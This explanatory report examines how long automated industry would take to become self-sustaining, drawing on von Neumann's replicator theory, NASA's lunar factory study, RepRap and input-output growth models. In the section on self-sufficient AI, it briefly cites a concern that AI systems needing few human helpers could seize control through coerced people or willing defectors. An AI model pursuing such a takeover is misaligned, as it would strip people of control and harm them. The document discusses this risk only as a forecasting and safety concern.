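# How Long Automation Takes to Reach Self-Sustaining Production, and How Well Analogies Forecast It

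## What does it mean for automated production to sustain itself?

Automated production is self-sustaining when it can repair, replace and expand itself without human labour. Its mines, power stations, refineries, chip plants and assembly lines would together build their own replacements as they wore out. No such system exists. Factories today use many robots, but people still fix the machines, splice the cables and decide what to build next.

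After the Second World War, before industrial robots existed, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself. Engineers later tried to design factories based on his logic. Progress in AI has revived interest in the subject, and forecasters now ask how long it will take, once machines can do general human work, for industry to run and grow without people. Their estimates in 2026 differ by decades, partly because they disagree about robots and factories and partly because they are timing different things.

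### Copying and closure

Von Neumann pictured a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. Following an instruction tape, it picks up parts, throws back any the tape doesn't call for, and joins the rest together. It then copies the tape into its offspring and switches the offspring on. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the record of a summer study that designed a self-copying factory for the Moon, points out that the machine is given its parts, which are already quite sophisticated. If the parts are complete enough, replication becomes trivial. For example, a robot that only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished robot would count as reproducing itself. So a claim of self-replication means little unless we know what the machine starts from. The study team proposed a series of milestones: copying from finished parts, then from feedstock (bars, plates, ingots), and finally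 from raw materials alone, the only stage that looks like an industry.

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and know-how that a system can supply itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a book-length survey, treats each component separately. A system has parts closure if it can make every one of its parts, matter closure if it can work materials in all the ways its own construction requires, energy closure if it can generate enough power in the right forms, and information closure if it can control the whole process. A closed system still takes in sunlight and ore, but from local sources that it manages without help. NASA's team added tests of quantity and speed, since a plant might be able to make every part and still make too few, or make them too slowly.

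Filling one gap can open others, because a missing part calls for a new machine, and some of that machine's parts are missing too. The list of parts stays finite only if each part adds, on average, less than one new part to it. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, gives a similar condition for a whole network. Let A be a table of how much of each product the network uses up in making one unit of any product, x the list of outputs, and d the outputs that must be left over, including replacement equipment. The network can work if some non-negative x satisfies (I − A)x ≥ d, which requires the largest eigenvalue of A to be below one in size. For example, if making a tonne of machinery uses up 0.6 tonnes of machinery, the plant must make 2.5 tonnes to have one left over. If it uses up 1.1 tonnes, no amount of output is enough. Turyshev cautions that the condition shows only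 that the quantities balance, not that the necessary processes exist.

Closure percentages usually refer to mass, which is a poor guide to whether a factory can sustain itself. NASA calculated that processing between 2 and 14 kg of lunar soil per kilogram of product would yield over 90% of the required elements by mass. Getting all of them would take 45 kg of soil per kilogram of product for a factory built from 18 elements, and 2,984 kg for one built from the 84 elements used in American industry. The team therefore suggested importing the last 5–10% as "vitamin parts". Microchips head most lists of such parts because a chip-making machine weighing several tonnes contains only a few ounces of chips. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio of machine mass to chip mass at about 35,000 to 1. Turyshev points out that a factory that is 99% local by mass can depend completely on the electronics, seals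 and catalysts in the remaining 1%.

Even a small import share adds up to a large mass as factories multiply. If a 100-tonne factory imports 4% of its mass, the first copy needs 4 tonnes from outside, and ten doublings, which give 1,024 factories, need about 4,100 tonnes in total. This is why Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, insist on eventually making chips on the Moon, even though nearly full closure is far easier than full closure. On Earth, the missing inputs don't have to be launched, and they may well include a technician. Turyshev counts outside expertise, software checks and calibration standards as imports if the system cannot do without them.

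A system can also look closed because it is drawing down its stores. Turyshev gives the example of a settlement that uses 4 tonnes of water a day, recycles 98% of it and holds 200 tonnes in reserve. With no new supply, the reserve lasts 6.85 years. At 99.9% recycling it lasts 137 years, but it still runs out. He would not call any such system "self-sustaining" and would instead state how long it can go without deliveries. The same measure is useful on Earth, where an automated industry with warehouses full of spare bearings could keep running for quite a while after its builders were gone, even if it could not replace itself.

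### Why the thing that copies itself is a network

Industry has never worked by having one robot build another, as in the popular picture, and there is little reason to expect it to start. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast automated factories could multiply, describes machines in many factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Only together can they reproduce the whole set. Metzger and colleagues avoid the term "self-replicator" for the same reason, since one site can make all the chips and ship them to every other site, and no site has to contain a full set of anything. *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) formally defines a set of machines as self-replicating if, given some set of resources, it generates that same set of machines, so no single member needs to be able to copy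 itself.

Freitas and Merkle quote an argument that a network of factories can reproduce itself: the factories of the United States, taken together, can evidently make more factories, "or where else did they come from?" The world's factories are a safer example, since America imports machinery. They show that a network can meet its own needs for matter and energy, but not that it can do without human labour, because people work in all of them. Freitas and Merkle call an economy self-replicating whether people or computers control it, but self-sustaining production has to run without people, and whether it can is in doubt. Their evidence that artificial systems can achieve information closure is the computer virus. It spreads unaided, but copying a file on hardware that somebody else built is much easier than running a copper mine.

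Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, made finished cars using ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines and plantations. It had nearly complete closure in the manufacture of cars, but it was not self-replicating, because cars do not build assembly lines. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) describes self-replication as production in which the means of production is itself the product. A count of humanoid robots is therefore only a partial measure of progress, because the power stations, smelters and machine shops behind them have to multiply as well. NASA's team did not know how small a complete network could be.

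### Self-sufficient AI and its weaker versions

At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a sharper milestone called self-sufficient AI. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, robots and factories behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. She thinks it is more likely than not to exist within ten years.

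Under this definition, the AIs would have to maintain and eventually replace the hardware they run on. They might grow for a time by making their own software more efficient, but after that they would need to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, and build buildings and power plants. To do this "indefinitely," they would also have to find new materials when the old ones run short, protect against geomagnetic storms, and in time do science that humans have not done. Because Cotra's definition requires the AIs themselves to be copied, it includes the semiconductor industry, which is probably the hardest one to automate completely.

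Capability alone does not meet Cotra's test. If AIs could run power plants through robots but people still did the work by hand, the AIs might not be able to get the robots built in time once the people were gone. Cotra accepts that the milestone depends on deployment because she expects companies to automate the AI supply chain within a couple of years of being able to. If they take longer, the gap between capable machines and self-sufficient ones will be longer too. She also expects a period in which robots do nearly everything, a few people do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether those people are replaceable.

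In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, discuss weaker milestones for that murky period. These milestones vary in how many people the system still needs and how skilled those people have to be. Cotra's example is an AI population with millions of robots and about a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI directs. Lee grants that AI could direct people this way a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks a thousand people is too few. If a robot can do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be in Chile for the other 1%, and the same is true of work on telephone poles and in crawl spaces everywhere. He guesses that the system would need tens of millions of people, though he says he is unsure.

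Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the supply chain and track the number as it falls. The number matters to her because of the risk of an AI takeover. A system that needs a few hundred helpers could rely on coerced people or willing defectors, but that would be much harder for a system that needs a million.

### Where the clock starts and stops

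Forecasters choose different start and end points for the interval they estimate. Lee starts from a working prototype with all the physical abilities of a person and allows 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Forethought distinguishes two later starting points. The first is AI that can do all cognitive work, after which AI directs human workers. The second is robots that can do all manual work, after which factories can multiply without people. Forethought tentatively estimates that the first doubling of the robot stock after this second point would take between a year and a few years. Lee's 20 years and Forethought's one year could both be correct because they cover different intervals. Cotra's ten years start from the present, so they also include the time needed to invent the robots.

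The possible end points are just as far apart. One is production that can barely keep itself going without people, which a small industry might manage at a fraction of today's output. Another is the first doubling of output, and a third is output greater than that of today's entire economy. These could happen in a different order. For example, if people still did the last 1% of each job, output could double several times before production could keep going without them.

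Suppose a stock of machines K grows at a continuous rate g, so that dK/dt = gK and K(t) = K₀e^(gt). The doubling time T satisfies e^(gT) = 2, so T = ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g. At 3% a year, a stock doubles in 23 years. Doubling every year requires a continuous rate of 69%. The number of doublings between two sizes is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Growing from 10,000 machines to 100 million is a 10,000-fold increase, or 13.3 doublings. That takes about 13 years if the stock doubles yearly and under 7 if it doubles every six months. Freitas and Merkle do the same calculation for machine shops that take from about a month to a year to copy themselves. A millionfold expansion is about 20 doublings, so it takes roughly 2 to 20 years.

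If the number of machines still doubles every year, the time required depends on the start and end points. Growing from 10,000 machines to 20,000 takes one year, and growing to a billion takes 16.6 years. Starting from a single prototype instead adds 13.3 years.

Wear also slows growth. Turyshev writes the growth of a stock as new production minus retirement, and retirement can offset most of the production. Machines that would double in number every year without wear take 3.6 years to double if they last two years on average, and the 13-year climb to 100 million then takes 48 years. The calculation also assumes a constant rate. Forethought expects the rate to rise as robots become cheaper to make, and calls the accelerating growth that follows when automated factories build more and better automated factories an industrial explosion.

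A doubling time can be forecast by calculation or by analogy. A forecast by calculation derives it from measured quantities, as when Forethought compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value the factory adds in a year. A forecast by analogy applies the timing of a known case (the source) to an unknown one (the target). Lee reasons this way from Starship's sidewalk delivery robots to humanoid robots. The delivery robots seemed to him about to appear everywhere, but six years later they had not. A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes serve as the base rate for a new one. For Lee's purpose, it might be every robot that once worked well in a demonstration, including those that never came into wide use. In practice, forecasters combine these methods. Cotra asks whether one shouldn't simply extrapolate, as with solar panels and batteries, if production of capable robots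 were visibly doubling each year. The extrapolation is a calculation, but the confidence that the trend will last comes from the analogy with solar panels.

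## What did earlier designers of self-replicating factories predict, and what was built?

Engineers have proposed self-copying factories since the 1950s, and several predicted when one might be running, but nobody has built one. RepRap, a desktop 3D printer, is the only design that has multiplied in practice, and people assembled every copy.

### What von Neumann proved

Von Neumann took up the problem in the late 1940s. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of mid-century work on self-reproducing machines, he was looking to biology for principles that would help him design immensely complex machines. He had to get around the objection that a machine seems to need a description of itself in order to copy itself. Because that description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

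His solution has four parts. The constructor reads a description of a machine and builds that machine from standard parts. The copier duplicates any description without acting on it. The controller runs the other two in the right order. The fourth part is a description of the other three, but not of itself. The controller first has the constructor build a new constructor, copier and controller from this description, then has the copier duplicate the description and gives them the duplicate. This avoids an infinite regress because the parent machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy.

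To make the argument rigorous, von Neumann followed a suggestion from the mathematician Stan Ulam and replaced the physical parts with squares on an unlimited checkerboard. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its four neighbours. Nearly all squares start blank, and signals from active squares turn blank ones into working components. NASA's team credits him with a formal proof that a pattern on this board can act as a general-purpose computer, build any finite machine the available components allow, and therefore build itself.

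This shows that machine self-copying is logically possible. It has no bearing on how long copying takes, because the board has steps instead of seconds, blank squares are free and nothing wears out. Even the version with physical parts ignored fuel and energy, as Jones, Haufe and colleagues, in *RepRap*, a 2009 account of the printer, point out. They also cite an estimate of 32,000 parts for its chassis alone. (Von Neumann's separate model of a growing economy does yield a rate, and the next section describes it.)

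### Plans for the seashore and the Moon

The mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed the earliest practical use for self-replicating machines that Freitas and Merkle found. *Artificial Living Plants* (Moore, 1956) describes a solar-powered machine moored at the seashore. It would take magnesium and chlorine from the water, nitrogen and oxygen from the air, and silicon from the beach, and turn them into wires, gears, pipes and tanks for a copy of itself. Its owners would harvest the copies for their metal or use them to make fresh water.

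Moore thought von Neumann had solved the main logical problem, and he expected chemistry to be the hardest part. If engineers could find a scheme that used a short list of materials and simple, known processes, he guessed that the whole design problem would take five or ten years and $50–75 million. If they needed new chemical processes, it might take decades and hundreds of millions. It is hard to say whether anyone ever found a scheme that met the first condition. He also thought the machine would be easier to achieve than human flight to other planets, though seventy years later nobody has done either.

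The doubling time in Moore's article is a target. He wrote that a population of machines would be very successful if it doubled in six months or a year, but a poor investment if it took as long to double as money does at compound interest. He also explained why larger machines take longer to copy. The energy needed to make a machine grows with its volume, while the sunlight it collects grows with its area. A machine twice as long, wide and high needs eight times the energy but collects only four times the light, so it takes twice as long to copy. Moore concluded that the machine should be small, or at least very thin.

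NASA's lunar factory was designed in much more detail. Eighteen educators and fifteen NASA engineers took part in the 1980 summer study (Freitas, 1981, *Report On The NASA/ASEE 1980 Summer Study*). The team working on replication chose a "seed" factory of 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried. Previous studies had put partly self-replicating lunar factories at 15 to 107 tonnes and an interstellar version at 433 tonnes, so 100 seemed a reasonable trial value. Some equipment, such as the acid-leaching plant, was also close to the smallest size at which its design would still work.

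The replication time of one year was likewise an assumption. The team estimated that producing 100 tonnes of factory components per working year would require 63 to 146 tonnes of machinery. Most of that range came from the chemical plant, which they estimated at 15 to 76 tonnes. Dividing the total machinery mass by the assumed output gives a replication time of 0.6 to 1.5 working years. One year was therefore consistent with the team's mass estimates, but they had no working plant to check it against, and NASA's report calls the values "only crude estimates".

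In the study's growth table, each working year also takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would sit idle through the two-week lunar night. According to the text, output could reach about a million tonnes a year "in just 10 years", but in the table this takes 20 calendar years.

It also uses the faster of the study's two growth formulas. In the slower one, each factory builds only its own copy, so the number doubles every working year, and N factories exist after 1 + log₂N years, including a year to unpack the seed. In the faster one, all existing factories work together on the next one, which takes 1/N of a year, and the time to reach N factories is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For large N, the number then grows by a factor of about 2.72 a year instead of 2. After ten working years, the slower formula gives 51,200 tonnes of annual output and the faster one gives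 1.24 million. After eighteen, they differ by a factor of 280. The faster formula assumes that thousands of factories can build one more together without losing any time to transport or coordination, which seems very optimistic.

Another group working in 1980 estimated a much shorter copying time. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a 37-tonne lunar installation whose machine shop could duplicate itself, a chemical plant and a mass driver (an electromagnetic launcher) in 90 days. This estimate assumes that the chemical plant processes at least 40 times its own mass each year, so a 6-tonne plant could process 60 tonnes of soil in three months. Neither group had a machine to time, so both copying times are estimates. The two designs copy different sets of equipment, which may explain some of the gap between 90 days and two calendar years.

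In the study's closing section, *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the team urges NASA to have the factory operating on the Moon "early in the next century". The abstract mentions making such missions feasible by the end of the twentieth century, and Freitas gives 25 to 50 years as the horizon for the study as a whole, or 2005 to 2030. None of these dates came from a calculation. In *Realization*, the section on how to proceed, the team proposes hiring contractors to extrapolate progress in automation and predict when the factory would become feasible, so it evidently had not made that prediction itself.

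### Machines that copied part of themselves

NASA's team wanted to begin at once with a laboratory robot that would assemble another robot from supplied parts. In 2003, Suthakorn and colleagues demonstrated something close to this, a robot that assembled a replica of itself in 135 seconds from prefabricated subsystems, using three assembly stations. Jones and colleagues describe two predecessors. In the 1950s, Lionel and Roger Penrose made wooden blocks that locked together into copies of a pattern when shaken. In 2002, Moses built a machine out of sixteen types of snap-fit parts, but it wasn't stiff enough to finish a copy without help. All three systems started from finished parts, the easiest of NASA's milestones, so we can infer very little from the 135-second result about how long a factory that starts from ore would take to copy itself.

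Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at Bath University, started RepRap in 2004 to automate the making of parts. The RepRap machine builds objects from layers of melted plastic and can print many of its own components. The rest had to be cheap and easy to buy. Bowyer deliberately left assembly to people because machines are accurate and tireless but less dexterous. In return, owners would get household goods, which the machine could make when it wasn't printing parts for another printer.

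The first child machine, built from parts that its parent had printed, made its own first part on 29 May 2008 and worked as well as the parent. The printer made 48% of its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers, or 13% counting them. The share by mass is lower still. The printed parts occupy 1.2 litres, which is at most about 1.5 kg of plastic in a 14 kg machine. Printing them takes roughly 60 to 80 hours at the machine's stated speed. This is the closest thing to a measured replication time in the whole history, but it covers only about a tenth of the machine by mass and excludes assembly.

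The population grew much more slowly than the printing time would allow. It rose from four machines at the start of 2008 to about 2,500 by October 2009, doubling roughly every two months. Jones and colleagues (2011) later put the total at about 4,500 after two and a half years, so the next doubling was on course to take more than a year. These counts are rough, are based partly on sales of electronics kits, and include machines that companies had laser-cut. Even so, a machine could print its parts in three days, while the population took months to double. Most of that time passed before people wanted another machine, bought the remaining parts and put it together.

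The project also forecast what share of its own parts the printer could make. In *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, Sells (2009) expected that a redesign could raise that share to 67% in the near future, and that new tool heads for resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer could raise it to 94% in the "mid-future". He didn't expect the printer to make its motors, cable, heating element and some of its electronics until the far future. The next version made 46% of its parts, slightly less than the first. The project has since claimed 70% on the RepRap website, where it lists electric circuitry as a job for future versions and leaves chips for later.

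Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) estimates that an "infinitesimal percentage" of printer owners print other printers, because a mass-produced one costs much less than printing a set of parts and buying the rest. RepRap helped put 3D printers in a great many homes and workshops, but most of those printers were made by ordinary manufacturing.

### Starting with less than a full factory

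Metzger and colleagues first published the most recent detailed plan in 2013. They proposed starting on the Moon with equipment that could not copy itself and upgrading it over six generations. The first set would weigh 7.7 tonnes and consist of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metals refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots controlled from Earth and a power station. The second generation would be 2.5 times as heavy for the same work, because the first alloys would be poor. The share of electronics made on the Moon would rise from 90% in the third generation to 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth. Deliveries from Earth would total 12 to 41 tonnes over about 20 years.

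In this model, the time a set of equipment takes to copy itself depends on its mass divided by how fast its printers make parts. The baseline case assumes each printer makes 0.5 kg an hour, but commercial machines managed 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At those speeds, a generation would take up to ten years instead of two, and the plan would run well past its twenty-year schedule. Metzger and colleagues suggest closing the gap by printing moulds and casting most parts in metal. Growth is just as sensitive to sunlight. If the equipment has power for 40% of each lunar month instead of 70%, the final industry is less than a tenth the size.

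The schedule also depends on robots improving as fast as the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted, with lizard-level machines in 2020, mouse-level in 2030, monkey-level in 2040 and human-level in 2050. Under the plan, mouse-level robots, which learn from simple feedback, would be enough to finish the work on the Moon. Moravec put abstract reasoning at the last stage, but software reached it well before robots became good at manual work, so his forecast is a doubtful guide to when a robot could assemble a chip-making machine. The plan also leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), a later argument for the same kind of industry, allows "several decades".

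| Design | Starting mass | Closure | Replication time | Schedule | Supplied from outside | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, seashore machine (1956) | No figure | Full | 6–12 months, as a target | 5–10 years, or decades with new chemistry | The design | No machine |
| NASA, lunar factory (1980) | 100 tonnes | Full in principle; 90–95% by mass as the cheaper option | 1 working year (2 calendar years), assumed | Early 21st century | Chips, bearings, precision instruments, perhaps remote control | No factory |
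| Jones and colleagues, RepRap (2008) | 14 kg | 48% of parts, or 13% with fasteners | 60–80 hours of printing, plus assembly | 94% of parts in the "mid-future" | Motors, electronics, rods, fasteners, plastic, assembly | Printers common, few of them self-made |
| Metzger and colleagues, lunar industry (2013) | 7.7 tonnes, then 12–41 in total | Full by the sixth generation | 2 years per generation | About 20 years | Early robots and electronics, remote operators | No seed on the Moon |

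### Replication time and the time to closure

Jones and colleagues wrote in 2009 that no artificial machine had yet copied itself from raw materials without assistance, and no machine is known to have done so since. The replication times in the table are therefore untested, and we can't tell from existing machines whether a lunar factory would copy itself in 90 days, two years or ten. Only the forecasts of when closure would be reached can be checked so far, and they were too early. Moore's ten years ended in 1966, and the period described as "early in the next century" is over or very nearly over.

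Nobody paid for the programmes, so their delay can't be blamed on technical problems. But Metzger and colleagues argue that the technology development NASA's team asked for took place anyway over the following three decades, mostly in commercial industry. They could replace the 4.4 tonnes of mining robots in the 1980 design with 0.35 tonnes of excavators, based partly on machines they had field-tested. Nobody combined the improved components into a factory that could copy itself.

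RepRap is more informative because people actually tried it. Its designs were free and it had thousands of users, but they still had to buy motors and electronics, much the same items that the lunar designers had planned to import. This is partly because a printer that makes its own motors saves little when a motor costs a few dollars. The same will be true of most factories on Earth while their suppliers stay in business. The lunar designers expected launch costs to create the incentive that RepRap's owners lacked. If closure on Earth has to wait for a similar incentive, it could come long after it is technically possible.

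The proposed schedules haven't become shorter either. Moore hoped for five to ten years, NASA's team for more than twenty, and Metzger and colleagues for about twenty, with a start date 57 years after Moore's. This pattern is discouraging but weak evidence, because there are only a handful of plans, they differ in scope, and the later ones drew on the earlier ones.

A better reason not to apply this record directly to current forecasts is that all the factory designs needed automation that didn't exist yet. Their dates therefore included the wait for capable robots as well as the time needed to build an industry with them. Waiting for those robots could account for most of the delay so far. Lee and Forethought measure time from when the robots work, and none of these projects reached that point.

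## How fast could a fully automated economy copy itself?

Once robots can do all manual work, industry can double only as fast as its equipment can make more equipment. Forecasters can estimate this doubling time without observing a self-copying factory, using national accounts data on how much equipment factories hold and how much they produce. Most of these estimates are about a year, and all of them assume that automation is already complete.

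### Two rough estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made two such estimates in Forethought's 2025 note. Both apply to the point when automated factories start to multiply, and assume today's equipment and plenty of AI to run it. They guess that an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers, would already have raised physical output about tenfold, a one-time gain. Workers would be about twice as productive, firms would be about three times as well run, and twice as many people would do manual work because AI would have taken over the office jobs. Machines that build things at a microscopic scale might come after the automated factories.

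The first estimate compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value the factory adds in a year. If a plant worth $1 billion turns out $1 billion of new plant a year, it can replace itself in a year. Forethought applies this to American manufacturing in 2022, giving $2.6 billion for value added and $5.4 billion for physical capital. Both figures must be in trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series, which republishes data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, has value added of $2.668 trillion, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* has the bureau's figure for fixed assets, $5.464 trillion. The slip does no harm, because the ratio is the same either way: 5.464 / 2.668 is 2.05 years. (The note also prints the formulas for both estimates upside down, but its arithmetic uses them the right way up.)

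Strictly, 2.05 years is the time the equipment takes to produce its own value. If new equipment starts work at once, the stock grows at 1/2.05, or 49% a year, and doubles in 1.4 years. But some of that value has to replace worn-out machines, which lengthens the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar keep the two-year figure and adjust it by judgement. Human labour is roughly half the cost of making equipment, and robots would have to take over that work. Davidson and Hadshar think round-the-clock operation would more than make up for this. Better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. They settle on roughly a year or less.

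Their second estimate is the time a robot takes to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of a very good worker might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

This estimate is too short because a robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If firms normally spread that cost over ten years, but the robot population has to double in one, each robot must account for ten times the usual share. Doubling in five months would also require building new factories in weeks, when they now take a year or two. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and free AI labour in design and management lowers it to about one. Davidson and Hadshar trust this estimate less than the first.

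The note's main text puts the initial doubling time at about a year, but its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

### Why growth might speed up

Forethought expects the growth rate to rise, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. An experience curve describes this as a regular fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production. If robots and factories take half as much effort to make, the same industry can make twice as many, and its growth rate doubles.

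Davidson and Hadshar had no reliable curve showing how the cost of robots falls as production grows, so they collected published curves for other industries. Costs have halved after production doubled 1 to 2.5 times in hardware, 2 to 10 times in energy, and about 3 times in the economy as a whole. Computer chips, a well-known exception, needed only 0.2 of a doubling. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled.

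Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve every n doublings. Each doubling then takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before. With n = 3, the first four doublings take 1, 0.79, 0.63 and 0.5 years, and the first ten take 4.4 years in total. Ten doublings take 2 years with n = 1 and 5.8 years with n = 5, compared with ten years if costs stayed constant.

The formula can't hold for long, though. With n = 3, the doubling times add up to less than 4.9 years no matter how many doublings occur, so the formula implies infinite output within five years. Forethought's most aggressive extrapolation reaches a doubling time of under a second. Forethought sensibly sets the limit at days or weeks instead, by comparison with fast-breeding animals. It also warns that if other equipment, such as power stations, improved more slowly than robots, that equipment could slow overall growth.

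A more basic problem is that experience curves track cost in money. A product can get cheaper because making it takes fewer workers, but that does little for an industry whose labour is already almost free. Such an industry grows faster only if it needs less equipment per unit of output, and the next calculation shows that American industry has been needing more.

### Counting what every industry needs

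The most detailed calculation is by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. He summarises it in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and gives the workings in a series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost.

Binder starts from input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for war. The steel projection is encouraging, but it covered only five years, in an economy that still ran on human labour. An automated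 economy would differ much more from the economies the tables describe.

The tables show what each industry uses up. If we also know how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out, we can calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady growth an economy's production methods allow if all output is reinvested.

For example, suppose an economy has two industries, machines and materials. Making $1 of machines uses up 30 cents of materials, and making $1 of materials uses up 40 cents of other materials. To make $1 of output a year, a machine plant needs 60 cents of machinery and a materials plant needs 80 cents. Each year, wear destroys 10 cents of the machine plant's machinery and 20 cents of the materials plant's.

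If the economy makes $100 of machines a year, it needs $50 of materials: $30 for the machines and $20 for making the materials themselves. The two industries hold $60 and $40 of machinery, for a total of $100. In each industry, $10 of machinery wears out every year, so $20 of the $100 of new machines replace old ones and $80 add to the stock. The stock therefore grows at 80 / 100, or 0.8 a year, and doubles in 0.693 / 0.8 years, a little over ten months.

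With many industries, the same balance becomes a matrix equation. Let x be the list of outputs. Per unit of each industry's yearly output, A is the table of inputs used up, D the equipment worn out and B the equipment held. If every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything, then

(I − A − D)x = gBx.

The left side is the output left after industry has used up its inputs and replaced worn equipment. The right side is the new equipment that growth requires. The highest sustainable g comes with one mix of outputs, which in the example was two dollars of machines for every dollar of materials. Turyshev's condition for a self-supporting network tests only whether there is a surplus. This equation also gives how fast the surplus can build a second network.

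Binder's calculation covers 398 industries in the American tables for 2017, the most recent available, plus two new ones that supply robots and computing. He prices a robot body at $30,000 and assumes that it works nearly all the time, replacing about four full-time workers. One AI server replaces more than a hundred workers. The robots and servers cost little compared with the plants they work in, so paying for them barely slows growth. He revised these two industries in May 2026, which lowered the rates somewhat. The main revised results are as follows.

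| What the calculation includes | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plant used as it is today | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computing at central prices, plant used as today | 0.56 | 15 months |
| The same, with plant running round the clock | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with dearer mining and construction lags | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with some output going to consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |
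| Production methods re-optimised for cheap labour, plant running round the clock | 1 to 2 | 4 to 8 months |

"Round the clock" here means what the series calls "emergency" utilisation, which still leaves some time for maintenance. With no downtime, the 0.59 in the fourth row would be 0.95. The figures also assume that machines age at the same rate however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output instead, the emergency rates would fall by only about 0.025.

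Tables for other rich countries give similar rates, so the result isn't peculiar to the United States. But the calculation leaves out trade, so it treats everything American industry buys as something American industry could make. The "semiconductors" line in the accounts balances in dollars even if the country can't build the machines that print the finest chips. Closure in the accounts is therefore a much weaker condition than the parts closure that Freitas and Merkle describe.

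Forethought's and Binder's estimates are also not fully independent, so their agreement is less reassuring. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, with suggesting their first method, and both calculations use figures from the same bureau. If those figures misstate the amount of equipment that industry needs, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

### Changing the production methods

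The 2017 methods suit a country where labour is expensive and borrowing is cheap. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and getting equipment quickly would be worth far more, so Binder asks how much faster the economy could grow if industry adapted to these conditions, still without new inventions.

One simple change is to remove offices, payroll departments and lorry cabs, which factories without people don't need. This raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, if construction is as quick as the series suggests automation could make it. The series expresses more confidence in this change than in any of the others. Industry could also run average plants more like the best ones, and build lighter equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, because for nearly all its working life it is a negligible part of the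 total stock. Firms could also replace expensive fixed plant with robots. Together, the four changes raise the rate to about 1.3 to 1.4 a year.

The saving from lighter equipment is especially uncertain. For the upper end of that range, Binder had an AI model, Claude, estimate how much lighter designers could make each type of equipment, and he had no measurements to check its estimates. His estimate of the saving from substituting robots for plant extrapolates from studies of small changes in wages to a collapse in the cost of labour.

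As a separate test, he went back to American tables from 1947, 1963, 1972 and 1987. For the 97 products he could compare across the years, the calculation used the method from whichever year gave the fastest growth. With the other improvements, the rate reached 1.7 to 1.8. Much of heavy industry reverted to its oldest methods, which used more workers and less machinery. 1940s steel mills would be a good choice for a robot economy if steelworkers were nearly free.

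These older tables are also the best evidence against a simple reading of experience curves, in which growth speeds up as production accumulates. The von Neumann rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, despite seventy years of accumulated production. Over that period, firms replaced workers with machinery, which made goods cheaper but required more equipment per unit of output. Producers in an automated economy would have good reason to economise on equipment instead, and the growth rate might well improve quickly. But Forethought's curves come mostly from industries that were also saving labour, so we shouldn't assume that the growth rate would double after every few doublings of production.

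### Waiting for factories to be built

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction. The construction lag is the delay between committing resources to new capacity and getting output from it. A fast-growing economy loses more output to this lag because the resources could have been multiplying elsewhere.

Suppose that a stock of equipment K would grow at a rate a if new equipment started work at once. With a lag of τ years, the equipment that comes into service now was paid for by the smaller economy of τ years ago, so

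dK/dt = a·K(t − τ).

If growth is steady, K(t) = K₀e^(gt). Putting this into the equation gives gK₀e^(gt) = aK₀e^(g(t − τ)), and dividing both sides by K₀e^(gt) leaves

g = a·exp(−g·τ).

Since g appears on both sides, we solve for it by repeated substitution. For a = 0.8, the rate in the two-industry example, and τ = 0.5, a guess of 0.8 on the right gives 0.54 on the left. Substituting 0.54 gives 0.61, and further rounds settle at about 0.59. A half-year lag lengthens the doubling time from just over ten months to fourteen.

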